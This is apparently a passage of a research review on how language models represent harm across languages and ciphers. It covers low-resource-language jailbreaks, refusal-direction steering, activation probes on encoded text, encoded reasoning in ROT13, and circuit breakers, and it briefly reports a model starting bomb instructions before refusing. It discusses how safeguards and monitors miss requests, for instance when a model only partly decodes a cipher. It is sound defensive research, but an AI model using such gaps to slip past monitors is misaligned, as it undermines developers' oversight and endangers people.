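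From early in pretraining, the method produced the intended word at least about as often as ordinary translation for most language pairs. Activations taken from English alone had no large early advantage, which counts against the idea that separate spaces form first. However, some of the apparent gains came from changing which meaning of a word the model chose. In French, "avocat" can mean "avocado" or "lawyer", and the inserted average could shift the model from one to the other. The main experiments also covered only nouns in a single small model.

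Languages with a larger share of the training text connected better to the shared space. English made up 50% of EuroLLM's text for most of pretraining, French about 6% and Estonian about 1%. The model mostly failed to translate Welsh and Swahili, which were not in its training data. Cantonese was also absent, but the model translated it fairly well, presumably because it resembles Mandarin. A count of training examples in a language can therefore understate how well a model handles it when the training data includes plenty of text in a close relative.

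Models represent even some well-resourced languages only partly in the shared space. Tezuka and Inoue found that Japanese and Korean did not fully converge with English in the middle layers, while Dutch and Italian stayed close to English throughout. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), activations for high-resource languages resembled those for English whether or not the model solved the problem. For Thai, which has less training text, the resemblance was stronger when the model answered correctly. This could mean that a model maps only some Thai inputs into the shared space, so classifying a whole language as inside or outside it may be too crude.

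There is less evidence on unfamiliar scripts. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose which script to write in, used the logit lens and found word fragments in Latin letters in the last ten layers. This suggests that models may pass through a Latin spelling on the way to another script, but the researchers treat the finding as a sign of what the lens can decode, not as proof of a cause. They also warn that the lens is unreliable in early layers, where a model would first have to process an unfamiliar script.

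### Encoded text

The three-stage account could also apply to encoded text. A model might decode a cipher in its early layers and then treat it like any other text. Few researchers have traced how models process encoded text layer by layer, and the studies below don't examine Base64 separately.

In the broadest comparison, *OMNIGUARD*, Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3.3 70B's internal representations of English sentences with those of the same sentences in 53 natural languages and 20 encodings, including Base64 and Caesar ciphers. Like Wu and colleagues, they subtracted the similarity of unrelated sentences from the similarity of matching ones. The difference peaked at layer 57 out of 81 for natural languages and was much lower for the encodings.

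This shows that the model placed encoded sentences near their English versions less reliably than translations, but there are at least two possible reasons. The model may have been unable to read many of the 20 encodings, or it may have read some of them but represented their meaning differently. An average over all 20 encodings can't distinguish between these explanations. The measure also averages over every token in a sentence, so it could miss a meaning that appears at only a few positions. This seems quite possible when an encoding breaks a word into many fragments.

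Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, studied a model that had certainly learned the code. They trained a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 85,500 examples with the reasoning written in ROT13 and the final answer in ordinary text. They then tested it on 50 questions with two hidden steps, such as naming the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born. It answered 72% correctly while reasoning in cipher.

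At each layer, the researchers checked whether the logit lens gave the English word that the model was about to finish writing in ROT13. It did so most reliably around layer 58. They also compared the model's activations for names in plain English, such as "Sally Ride", with its activations during the ciphered reasoning. Similarity peaked where the cipher mentioned the same name, most clearly around layer 20. In the middle layers, then, the model represented a ciphered name much as it did the plain one.

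Fang and Marks used the lens to recover much of the reasoning without the key. They collected the most likely token at each step, dropped repeats and uncertain guesses, and had a small model rewrite the rest as a paragraph. Even the raw output included stretches that a person who had never heard of ROT13 could follow, such as "find out where Roosevelt was born many was born New York City state NY".

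However, ROT13 is an easy case because, unlike Base64, it always encodes a word the same way and keeps the spaces. The training was also light, and Fang and Marks note that it may have preserved the original model's English-like middle layers. A code that a model developed on its own during reinforcement learning might not map onto English as closely. The result suggests that a general language model can connect a cipher to its existing concepts after enough training. The open models Fang and Marks tried could not reason legibly in ROT13 without it.

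*ALICE* (2025) describes a small network built only to solve substitution ciphers. Its early layers dealt with single letters and short groups of letters, and its later layers built up longer, word-like sequences. This gives a rough idea of how decoding might proceed, but the network is not a general language model, so it provides little evidence about whether a general model links enciphered text to concepts like "weapon" or "poison".

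A model can also decode something without forming the concept in time to act on it. In another of Anthropic's examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to put together the first letters of the words in a phrase, which spelled "bomb". The model wrote out the word and began to give instructions before it refused. Anthropic says it spelled the word "unwittingly". If so, a safeguard that looked for the concept of a bomb while the model read the prompt might have found nothing.

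### One safeguard for many kinds of text

Where the shared middle exists, a developer could train a single classifier on activations from a few languages and use it on many others. When Verma and colleagues trained one on half of their languages and encodings, it classified harmfulness correctly 86% of the time across the natural languages and 73% across the encodings. An English-reading reviewer could check whether a feature for explosives is active without knowing the input's language, or read a rough English version of the middle layers. The shared middle could bring many inputs into both S (what safety training covers) and R (what reviewers can read).

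But a safeguard and a reviewer who both depend on shared internal concepts would tend to fail on the same requests. If a model represents a harmful request without using those concepts, neither a classifier trained on English nor the reviewer would have anything familiar to detect. Their failures would overlap less if developers wrote safety examples in each language and hired separate reviewers who could read it.

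The danger would be limited if a model could understand only the text that it maps into the shared space. Results from Verma and colleagues give this some support. Their classifier tended to do better in languages where the model was better at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, so the classifier was often weakest where the model understood least. The relationship was loose, though, and the risk comes from requests that the model understands well enough to answer but represents too differently for the safeguard to recognise.

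BLOOM's activations were similar for translations of the same text, so a classifier trained on them in one language might work in others. But the logit lens returned mostly meaningless symbols, which would not help a human reviewer, whatever languages they read.

Shared concepts may be less reliable for rare subjects, even in common languages. Körner and colleagues found that their inserted averages worked less well for infrequent words. For the rarest words in French and Spanish, the averages did worse than the model's ordinary translation. The researchers suggest that the shared space represents rare concepts poorly. They tested everyday vocabulary, and the names of toxins and laboratory techniques are rarer still. A safeguard that transfers well on requests about burglary might therefore transfer badly on requests about virology.

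## Whether models fail to recognise harm in low-resource languages or fail to act on it

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, put 520 harmful requests to GPT-4 and found that it answered under 1% of them in English, but 79% in at least one of four low-resource languages. They called this mismatched generalization and said they had shown how the safeguards failed, but not why.

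Translation alone has since become much less effective against commercial models. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tried 47 requests in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, peaking at 17.4% in Zulu. Conversations over several turns worked far better, but they also worked in English, so their success is little evidence that language matters.

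The cause is easier to study in small open models, because they still fail often in low-resource languages and researchers can read and change their activations. When such a model answers a harmful request in Burmese, it may have failed to recognise the harm, or recognised it and answered anyway. The answer alone doesn't show which happened. If the model recognised the harm, a tool that reads activations could still flag the request, and a developer might fix the problem with little new data. If it didn't, the tool would miss the same requests that safety training missed.

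At least in English, a model can recognise that a request is harmful without refusing it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the standard template that follows it, just before the reply. When the model went on to answer a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request still resembled those for harmful requests it refused, but by the end of the template they resembled those for harmless requests.

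Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the two signals have different effects. They followed each harmless request with a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to which the correct reply was "no". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction, computed at the end of the request, tended to change the reply to "yes", while pushing them along the refusal direction, computed at the end of the template, tended to leave it at "no".

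### Refusals and harmfulness scores in 23 languages

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto looked for a similar split between recognition and refusal in 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ten had more than 1%, seven had between 0.1% and 1%, and six had less than 0.1% (Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Swahili and Yoruba). In each language, they gave Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B the same 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests, using Google Translate for the non-English versions.

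On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in low-resource languages. They refused about 1% of harmless requests in high-resource languages and 10% in low-resource ones, so the harm gap fell from about 0.87 to 0.34. In low-resource languages, Gemma refused 70.3% of harmful requests, while Qwen refused 28.8%. In Yoruba, Qwen refused harmful and harmless requests at similar rates (43.5% and 39.8%).

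To see whether the models still registered harm, Aziz and colleagues computed one harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages together and used it to score requests in every language:

v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

s(x) = h(x) · v

Here μ_H is the average activation for harmful requests and μ_N is the average for harmless ones. Dividing by the length of the difference gives v a length of 1. The activation h(x) comes from the final token of request x at a chosen layer. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. In the earlier two-number example, the averages differed by (2, 0), so v is (1, 0). A request with the activation (2.5, 4) then has a harmfulness score of 2.5.

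The researchers chose the layer at which removing the direction reduced refusals most. In high-resource languages, removing it cut refusal of harmful requests to nearly zero in Qwen and to below 15% in the other two models, so the direction affects refusal.

The scores also separated harmful from harmless requests in low-resource languages. AUC was above 0.85 for most languages and well above chance even in the weakest, and it was sometimes high in languages where the model rarely refused. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower on average than those in high-resource languages.

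The AUC figures may be somewhat too high. The harmful requests came from collections written to test safety, while the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a general set of instructions. Unlike the matched requests in JailbreakBench, the two groups therefore differ in topic and style as well as in harm, and some of the separation could come from those differences.

### How a shift in scores can prevent refusal

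Suppose that a model refuses any request with a harmfulness score above 7. These scores are invented:

| Language | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 8, 9, 10 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Khmer | 4, 5, 6 | −1, 0, 1 |

In English, the model refuses all three harmful requests and answers the harmless ones. In Khmer, every harmful request still scores above every harmless one, so the AUC is 1, the same as in English. But no harmful request reaches 7, and the model answers them all.

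A few labelled examples are enough to find a better threshold. A developer who knows that one harmful Khmer request scores 5 and one harmless request scores 0 can set the threshold halfway between them, at 2.5, which classifies all six requests correctly. The developer can reuse what is already known about how the model represents harm and only has to find the boundary for Khmer.

A new threshold for the classifier does not change what the model does, however. The model still refuses only above 7, so the developer also has to raise the activations of the requests that the classifier flags. Because v has length 1, adding 4v to an activation raises its score by exactly 4:

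(h + 4v) · v = h · v + 4

The harmful Khmer requests now score 8, 9 and 10, and the model refuses them. In this example, adding 4v to every request would also work, since the harmless ones would reach only 5. In real data the two groups overlap, so adding it to every request would make the model refuse more harmless ones.

Aziz and colleagues found signs of such a shift when they added the direction to Qwen's activations in increasing amounts. Refusals rose in every group of languages, but they peaked at a larger amount in low-resource languages. One or two labelled examples of each kind in the target language often noticeably improved the classifier. With so few examples, adjusting the threshold on the existing direction usually worked better than computing a new direction for the language.

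Whether this counts as a failure to act depends partly on the definition. A lower score could mean that the model recognised the harm only weakly. The scores also come from the final token, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations mostly reflect whether the model will refuse. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support the paper's title. The paper's more careful conclusion is that a complete lack of information about harm cannot explain many of the failures.

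### Repairing refusal with a few examples

Aziz and colleagues' repair follows the same steps, with a better classifier. They computed a separate harmfulness direction for each of the ten high-resource languages, and trained a classifier on the activation's position along all ten instead of one pooled direction. They set its threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. If the classifier flags a request, the method adds the pooled direction to the model's activations; otherwise, the method removes any component along that direction, which makes an unnecessary refusal less likely.

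They report selectivity, which is the harm gap in percentage points. The figures below are averages over the six low-resource languages.

| Model | Unmodified | Repair with high-resource data only | Repair with target-language examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

With target-language examples, the average across the three models was 54.5. Two earlier steering methods, CAST and AdaSteer, averaged 33.6 and 6.8 with the same data. The unmodified models averaged 34.0, so CAST brought no improvement. AdaSteer did worse because it made the models refuse about half of the harmless requests.

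After the repair, the models refused 67.2% of harmful requests in low-resource languages, up from 43.9% but still well below the 87.9% in high-resource languages. Without examples in the target language, the repair made Llama worse. A direction can therefore transfer between languages without the same threshold working in both.

The failures that remained after the repair had different causes in different models. In Gemma, 93.7% of them were harmful requests that the classifier had labelled harmless. In Qwen, 67.8% were requests that the model still didn't refuse after the classifier had flagged them and the method had pushed them. Llama's failures were split about evenly between the two causes. A better threshold would therefore help Gemma much more than Qwen.

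Qwen's results in Amharic are the hardest to explain by a shifted threshold. The classifier flagged 83.6% of the harmful requests, but the unmodified model refused only 4.4%. After the push, the model still did not refuse 52.1% of all the harmful requests. Perhaps refusal in Amharic depends on something besides this direction.

Qwen may also have been unable to write a clear refusal in Amharic. The automatic judge had instructions to count a garbled reply as a non-refusal unless it clearly declined. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) had native speakers read replies from several small models, and they found that the Amharic script in Qwen2.5's replies was severely corrupted. Qwen may therefore have failed to produce Amharic at all in some of the replies counted as non-refusals, which would be much less dangerous than complying.

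The repair also worked on requests that did not come straight from machine translation. IndoSafety is a set of harmful requests that native speakers wrote or edited in formal and colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages. The repair raised the refusal rate on these requests from 6.0% to 68.1% in Qwen, from 14.9% to 88.7% in Gemma and from 16.2% to 60.4% in Llama. IndoSafety has no matching harmless requests, so these figures don't show whether the models got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

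### Refusal directions that transfer between languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, had already studied the same three models and several others. They built the original 14-language test set, which Aziz and colleagues later extended. They call a language "safety-aligned" if a model reliably refuses harmful requests in it.

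They computed a refusal direction from English requests and removed it while the models processed other languages. The models then answered far more harmful requests in every language. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai had much the same effect, and the models didn't refuse around 90% or more of harmful requests in the other safety-aligned languages. The directions from different languages were also roughly parallel. This suggests that the models use much of the same mechanism to refuse in different languages, as one might expect if they turn those languages into shared internal concepts. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) likewise describes a small set of shared pathways that carries refusal from high-resource languages to others.

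A shared mechanism leaves open why models still answer so many harmful requests in some languages. Wang and colleagues suggest that harmful and harmless requests form less distinct groups outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which for each request is

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to other requests in the same group and b is the average distance to requests in the other group. The overall score is the average over all requests. It is close to 1 for two tight groups that are far apart, around 0 for groups that overlap, and negative if requests tend to be closer to the wrong group.

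| Model | Compliance: English | German | Yoruba | Silhouette: English | German | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 82.9% | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 74.0% | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 56.6% | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

Every model separates harmful from harmless requests best in English, which fits the explanation. But by silhouette score, Llama and Qwen separate them better in Yoruba than in German, even though they answer far more harmful requests in Yoruba. Poor separation therefore can't be the main reason for that difference. A shift in scores could be the main reason, because the silhouette score doesn't change when both groups move together.

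Another of their results fits a shift at least as well. Harmful requests that the models answered tended to lie between the harmless requests and the harmful ones they refused. Moving the answered requests back towards the refused ones cut compliance from 100% to 25% or less in all six languages tested.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, pointed out that Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. She repeated the study on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, with three more languages: Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia) and Tajik. She also measured the effect of adding the English refusal direction.

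| Language | Compliance | Compliance after adding the English direction | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | not tested | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |

Adding the direction almost eliminated harmful answers in Belarusian but only halved compliance in Bashkir and Tajik. Wang and colleagues had seen something similar in Gemma, where adding the English direction reduced compliance to zero in most languages but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

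These results show that the English refusal direction can produce refusals in Bashkir and Tajik, but not that the model recognises harm in those languages. Adding a refusal direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests, and both studies measured its effect on harmful ones.

Ivanova also tried removing directions computed from the low-resource languages themselves. Compliance was already so high in Bashkir and Tajik that it had little room to rise, so she measured how much of that room each removal used:

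effect = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

Removing the English direction raised compliance in Tajik from 92.0% to 99.1%, eliminating about 89% of refusals. Removing the Tajik direction had no effect on refusals in Tajik. Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably affect refusal in any language. But removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, eliminating about 63% of refusals, so it must have something in common with the direction that affects refusal in Belarusian.

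The choice of layer may explain some of the weakness. At layer 30, where Ivanova computed the English direction, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to it. The two were more similar around layers 35 to 40, while the Tajik and English directions were most similar around layers 20 to 25. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), a study of eight languages, also found that safety signals peak at different layers depending on the model and language. Measuring only at a layer chosen for English could therefore miss a signal that appears at a different layer in another language.

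There are two other limits. Ivanova is not a native speaker of the three target languages, so she checked the machine translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and she was least confident in the Bashkir. The compliance figures also include any reply that isn't a refusal, even if the model misunderstood the request.

### Whether the findings conflict

The measurements behind the action-failure and poor-separation explanations are mostly compatible, even though the explanations sound like opposites. Aziz and colleagues tested whether harmful requests score higher along one direction, whereas Wang and colleagues and Ivanova tested whether harmful and harmless requests form distinct groups across all of the model's dimensions.

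An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. In it, an activation has two numbers, the first for harm and the second for topic. A harmful and a harmless request about burglary are at (1, 0) and (0, 0), and a similar pair about virology is at (1, 10) and (0, 10). The first number is higher for both harmful requests than for either harmless one, so the AUC along it is 1. But each request is 10 away from the other one in its group (harmful or harmless) and only about 5.5 away, on average, from those in the opposite group, so the silhouette score is about −0.45. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, many of which have nothing to do with harm, so a low silhouette score doesn't rule out a high AUC.

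Ivanova's low scores for Bashkir and Tajik therefore don't contradict the AUC results. She used a larger model and different languages, and she didn't measure AUC. Silhouette scores also vary with the model and where they are measured. Yoruba scored 0.085 in her 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.29 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Wang and colleagues tested.

Even the refusal rates are uncertain. In Yoruba, Wang and colleagues recorded 56.6% compliance for Gemma, while the figures from Aziz and colleagues imply 33.4%. For Qwen, the rates were 74.0% and 56.5%. Both groups tested the same models on prompts from the same source, but they used different automatic judges. Aziz and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators on 600 replies and found that it was more likely to misclassify an answer as a refusal than a refusal as an answer. That could explain some of the difference.

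*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison, reporting both AUC and silhouette scores for three models in 18 languages. It pairs each of 385 harmful requests with a harmless one of similar structure and length, which makes it harder to separate the two by topic or style. In Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, AUC was at least 0.85, although the models answered many of the harmful requests. Swahili had a much lower silhouette score than the other three, so the two measures can diverge in real models too.

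The signal itself seemed to break down in the languages with the least training text. AUC for Yoruba and Zulu fell towards chance in the late layers, and the silhouette score for Guaraní, an indigenous language of South America, was near zero or negative. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that in the middle group of languages, models mostly register harm too weakly to trigger refusal, and that in the lowest-resource group they may not register it at all.

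This plausibly reconciles the studies, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement over Yoruba, for which Aziz and colleagues found an AUC well above chance. The matched requests might have removed clues that made the earlier test easier, and the measurements came from different layers. Ifebi and colleagues also trained a new probe for each language, whereas Aziz and colleagues applied one direction to all of them. A new probe can find a signal that the high-resource direction misses, so this difference should have raised Ifebi and colleagues' AUC for Yoruba rather than lowered it.

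The results from Oppong and colleagues are harder to reconcile. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, with harmful requests that native speakers had corrected or adapted to local culture. They took the difference between average harmful and harmless activations in each language, and calculated how much of the English difference it retained:

retained = 100 × (d_English · d_language) / (d_English · d_English)

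Nearly every result was below 10%. The main exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%. Oppong and colleagues treat this as strong evidence against a universal representation of harm, at least in these languages.

The AUC can be high even when a language retains only a small part of the English gap between average scores for harmful and harmless requests. In the Khmer example, the gap is 5, compared with 7 in English, so Khmer retains 71%. If the harmful Khmer scores were instead 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the harmless ones −0.1, 0 and 0.1, Khmer would retain only 7%, but the AUC would still be 1.

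A negative figure is more of a problem, because it means harmful requests score lower than harmless ones on average. Oppong and colleagues found small negative values for the corrected translations in Qwen in both Amharic and Swahili. This makes an AUC well above 0.5 along the same direction unlikely, yet Aziz and colleagues reported one for each language. The layer probably does not explain the discrepancy, since the two groups measured Qwen at adjacent layers, 16 and 15. But they used different requests, and one group computed its direction from English alone while the other used ten languages. Either difference could matter, and no published comparison separates their effects.

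### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would use the same models, requests and judge for every language, including well-supported ones such as German and low-resource ones such as Belarusian, Swahili, Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik. Native speakers would write pairs of requests that differ only in whether they are harmful. The researchers would ask the model to restate each request in English and set aside any that it couldn't understand. Otherwise a failure to understand Tajik could look like a failure to recognise harm.

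They would then compare the harmful requests that the model answered, and only those, with their harmless partners. At several layers, and at both of the positions that Zhao and colleagues studied, they would measure the AUC of the direction from high-resource languages and of a probe trained on examples in the language itself. Finally, they would raise the scores in each language to their usual level in English and count refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately.

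If the threshold-shift explanation is right, the high-resource direction should separate the answered harmful requests from their harmless partners. Raising the scores should then make the model refuse the harmful requests again while it still answers most of the harmless ones. If the model doesn't recognise the harm, both detectors should do little better than chance, and raising the scores should increase refusals of harmful and harmless requests about equally.

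The probe trained in the low-resource language might also succeed where the direction found in high-resource languages fails. The model would then represent harm in the low-resource language, but in a form that its usual refusal mechanism doesn't use. Reviewers could detect this representation only with labelled examples in the language, which are scarce for Bashkir or Guaraní.

To help locate the fault, researchers could replace activations from a harmful Tajik request with those from its English version, one layer at a time, and check at which layer the model starts to refuse. If English activations from the end of the request restore refusal, the later steps work in Tajik and the fault lies in how the model represents the request. If the model still answers, the fault probably lies between recognition and refusal. Oppong and colleagues recommend this kind of test because their measurements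 show only correlations.

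## Whether safeguards built on a model's internals work on encoded text

A detector that works on a model's activations doesn't need to decode the input, because the model has already done so if it can. This could avoid the problem Wei and colleagues raised about small screening models, which let through text in any code that only the larger model can decode. It could also help human reviewers, since a person who can't read a cipher can still respond to the detector's alarm.

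*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with five ciphers. The team included researchers from Anthropic, which uses similar probes. The results are encouraging, but they depend on how the probe combines its scores and on which conversations it has to tell apart.

### How the probe scores a conversation

The probe looks for people seeking help with biological or chemical weapons. It runs while the model reads and writes, so it needs a score at every token. At token t, it joins the activations from all the model's layers into one long list, ψ_t, and computes

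z_t = w · ψ_t + b

where w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. A standard formula turns z into a probability of harm. A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of 2 gives 88%.

Scores for single tokens are noisy, so the probe averages the latest 16:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

Each training conversation has one label, harmful or harmless, which doesn't show which tokens make it harmful. Training therefore has to combine all the window averages into one score. Earlier probes gave most of the weight to the highest windows, so a few alarming words could determine the result. One probe flagged a novelist who wanted a believable name for a fictional disease and had suggested "Neo-Ebola".

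He and colleagues instead take the mean of the eight highest window averages, because they want an alarm to depend on several stretches of text. But neighbouring windows share most of their tokens, so one extreme token can still raise all eight. A second part of the training discourages such spikes by penalising uneven window scores in harmless conversations.

In use, the probe also computes a running average of the window scores, so a brief spike has little effect. Each new average is 10% of the current window's score plus 90% of the previous average. If the window score jumps from 0 to 5 and stays there, the running average is 0.5 after one token and about 3.3 after ten.

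The probe takes little compute. It has about 262,000 weights, while a classifier made by further training the same model added about 90 million and did about equally well on the biology tests.

### Five ciphers

Llama-3.1-8B could not read any of the five ciphers at first. He and colleagues gave a separate copy of the model further training on each one, then attached the original probe without retraining it. These are the AUCs for their probe before and after the model learned each cipher:

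| Cipher | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Letters replaced by code numbers | 0.613 | 0.980 |
| Letters reordered within each word | 0.620 | 0.988 |
| Letters replaced by grid positions | 0.615 | 0.971 |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 0.642 | 0.989 |
| Letters replaced by other letters | 0.615 | 0.987 |

On plain text, the AUC was 0.999. Three other probes gave similar results. Across all four probes and five ciphers, AUC ranged from 0.57 to 0.67 before the model learned the cipher and from 0.965 to 0.989 afterwards.

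The paper gives its headline AUC as "over 98.85%" in the abstract but "up to 98.85%" in the introduction. In the full results, an older probe scores 98.85% on the swapped-letter cipher, and only two of the 20 combinations score higher. The full range is therefore a better summary than either phrase.

The probe detected harm only when the model could read the cipher, which is also when the model could act on the request. Someone who teaches a model a secret code to get round its safeguards would therefore also enable the developer's existing probe to detect harm in that code. The developer would not need to know the code or collect examples of it. This is especially useful when customers train a model through a company's servers and the company can't keep their data.

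However, AUC can stay high despite a fairly large loss in performance. On plain text, the probe ranked about 1 in 1,000 pairs of conversations the wrong way round. After the model learned the ciphers, the probe got between 11 and 29 in 1,000 wrong. He and colleagues don't report how many harmful requests in cipher the probe would catch at a fixed rate of false alarms, which a developer would need to know.

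### Partial understanding

The experiment covers a model that can't read a cipher and a model trained to read it, but no model with partial ability. A model that reads a cipher badly might still understand enough of a request to answer it, and the probe could be weaker on such a model.

Suppose that every token in a window scores 4 when the model can read the whole request, and that the alarm goes off when the average reaches 2. If the model decodes only half the tokens and the others score −2, the average is 1 and the alarm doesn't go off, even though the model might still guess the request from the half it decoded. The penalty for uneven scores could make such misses more likely, because a partly decoded cipher might produce the isolated high scores that the penalty discourages.

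The cipher results hint that detection may improve gradually with understanding. Before the extra training, the four probes averaged 0.646 on the cipher that swaps neighbouring letters, which leaves most words looking misspelled, and 0.599 on the one that replaces every letter with another. But the difference is small, and He and colleagues didn't measure how much of each cipher the untrained model understood.

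Low-resource languages may be a better guide. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful requests scored lower in these languages, so a threshold set on English could miss many of them even where the AUC was high. A cipher that the model only partly understands could have the same effect.

A direct test would use copies of a model that understand a cipher to different degrees. For each copy, researchers would measure how many harmful encoded requests it answers usefully and how many the probe catches at its usual threshold. Attackers would have a gap to use only if, as understanding increased, useful answers came before better detection, because the probe would then miss some requests that the model could already carry out.

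### A probe that had learned the questions

Zhang and colleagues, whose refusal tests used look-alike letters, also checked whether their four models represented harm internally when the text was encoded. They fitted a probe to activations from plain requests, then applied it to the encoded versions. It separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every model. This seemed to show that the models' activations contained information about the harm, but that this information didn't affect whether they refused.

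They later withdrew the result because they had fitted the probe to plain versions of the same requests they tested it on in encoded form. When a model can decode a request, its activation for the encoded version is close to its activation for the plain one. A probe that has learned which individual requests are harmful will therefore score well on the encoded versions, even if it has learned nothing about harm in general.

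An invented example with two-number activations shows the problem. Suppose neither number is related to harm, and a harmful request is at (5, 1) and a harmless one at (1, 5). A probe that subtracts the second number from the first gives them scores of 4 and −4. If their encoded versions are at (4.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 4.5), they score 3 and −3, so the probe seems to transfer perfectly. But a new harmful request at (2, 5) also scores −3, and the probe classifies it as harmless. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and there were only 200 requests, so a probe could easily use a combination of numbers that fit those requests by chance.

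When Zhang and colleagues tested the probe on requests it had not seen, its AUC on encoded text fell to between 0.618 and 0.811, depending on the model. In every model, this was lower than its AUC on unseen plain requests. The harmful requests in their collection averaged 86 characters, compared with 74 for the others, and length alone gave an AUC of 0.654, which was higher than the probe's AUC on encoded text in at least one model.

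Their usual checks didn't catch the mistake. One compared the probe with probes fitted to shuffled labels, which shows whether there is a signal but not what it consists of. Another compared the probe's score with its scores on encodings that the models couldn't read. A request in one of these encodings produces activations that are not close to those of its plain version, so memorising the plain requests gives the probe little help. This check therefore missed the problem, which was worst in the encodings that the models could read.

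He and colleagues avoid this mistake by training and testing their probe on separate sets of conversations. Their results from before the extra training also help rule out some other shortcuts. For example, most of the ciphers preserve differences in length, yet the probes did little better than guessing until the model could read the text.

A shortcut based on topic is harder to rule out, because the model must also decode the text before it can recognize the topic. He and colleagues don't say which conversations they put into cipher. One of their two main biology tests compares about 7,000 attacks with 11,000 harmless everyday chats. The other contains only biology conversations, some of which break the rules. The plain-text AUC of 0.999 is above the probe's average of 0.982 across these two tests, which suggests that the conversations came from the easier test, the one with everyday chats.

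If so, the probe could have done well largely by detecting biology. The gap between the tests is large when false alarms have to be rare. On a version of AUC limited to false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, the probe scored 0.960 on the test with everyday chats and 0.683 on the one with biology conversations. The cipher experiment is good evidence that a probe can pick up decoded content, but much weaker evidence that it can tell a weapons request from a student's question when both are in the same cipher.

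The matching topics in Zhang and colleagues' test make it harder. Their probe scored lower on encoded text, which they say points towards a weakened internal signal, but they don't draw that conclusion because they tested only 100 requests of each kind. It remains unclear whether the models lose the information about harm or just don't use it.

### Circuit breakers

Other safeguards change the model instead of monitoring it. One of the best known is the circuit breaker, from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) by Zou, Phan and colleagues. It trains a model so that the internal states that would normally lead to harmful output lead somewhere else. The training compares the model with a frozen copy of the original on harmful text x and harmless text y, and minimises

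loss = c₁ · max(0, cos(h_old(x), h_new(x))) + c₂ · ‖h_old(y) − h_new(y)‖

h_old and h_new are the activations of the original and the changed model, and cos is their cosine similarity. The first term is smallest when the changed model's activations for harmful text are at right angles to the original ones, or at a wider angle. The second term is the distance between the old and new activations for harmless text, so keeping it small preserves ordinary behaviour. During training, the weights c₁ and c₂ shift the emphasis from disrupting activations for harmful text towards preserving those for harmless text.

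For example, suppose the original activation for a harmful text is (3, 0). If the new activation is also (3, 0), the cosine is 1 and the first part of the loss is at its highest. If training moves the new activation to (0, 3), the cosine is 0 and this part of the loss can't fall any further. The later layers then receive an activation that no longer leads to the harmful answer, and the model tends to produce nonsense or stop partway.

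Circuit breakers can work even when an unusual format prevents refusal, because they don't depend on the model deciding to refuse. However, the format must still produce the same harmful internal states that the circuit breakers were trained to disrupt. If a model turns a Base64 request into roughly the activations it would have for the English version, circuit breakers trained on English should disrupt those too. If it represents the request differently, neither part of the loss covers that case unless the developer included encoded examples in training. The same applies when the model encodes its answer.

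### Removing the weights behind harmful answers

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* lists circuit breakers among the defences that later researchers found were not robust. The study takes the more drastic approach of pruning, which sets some of the model's weights to zero.

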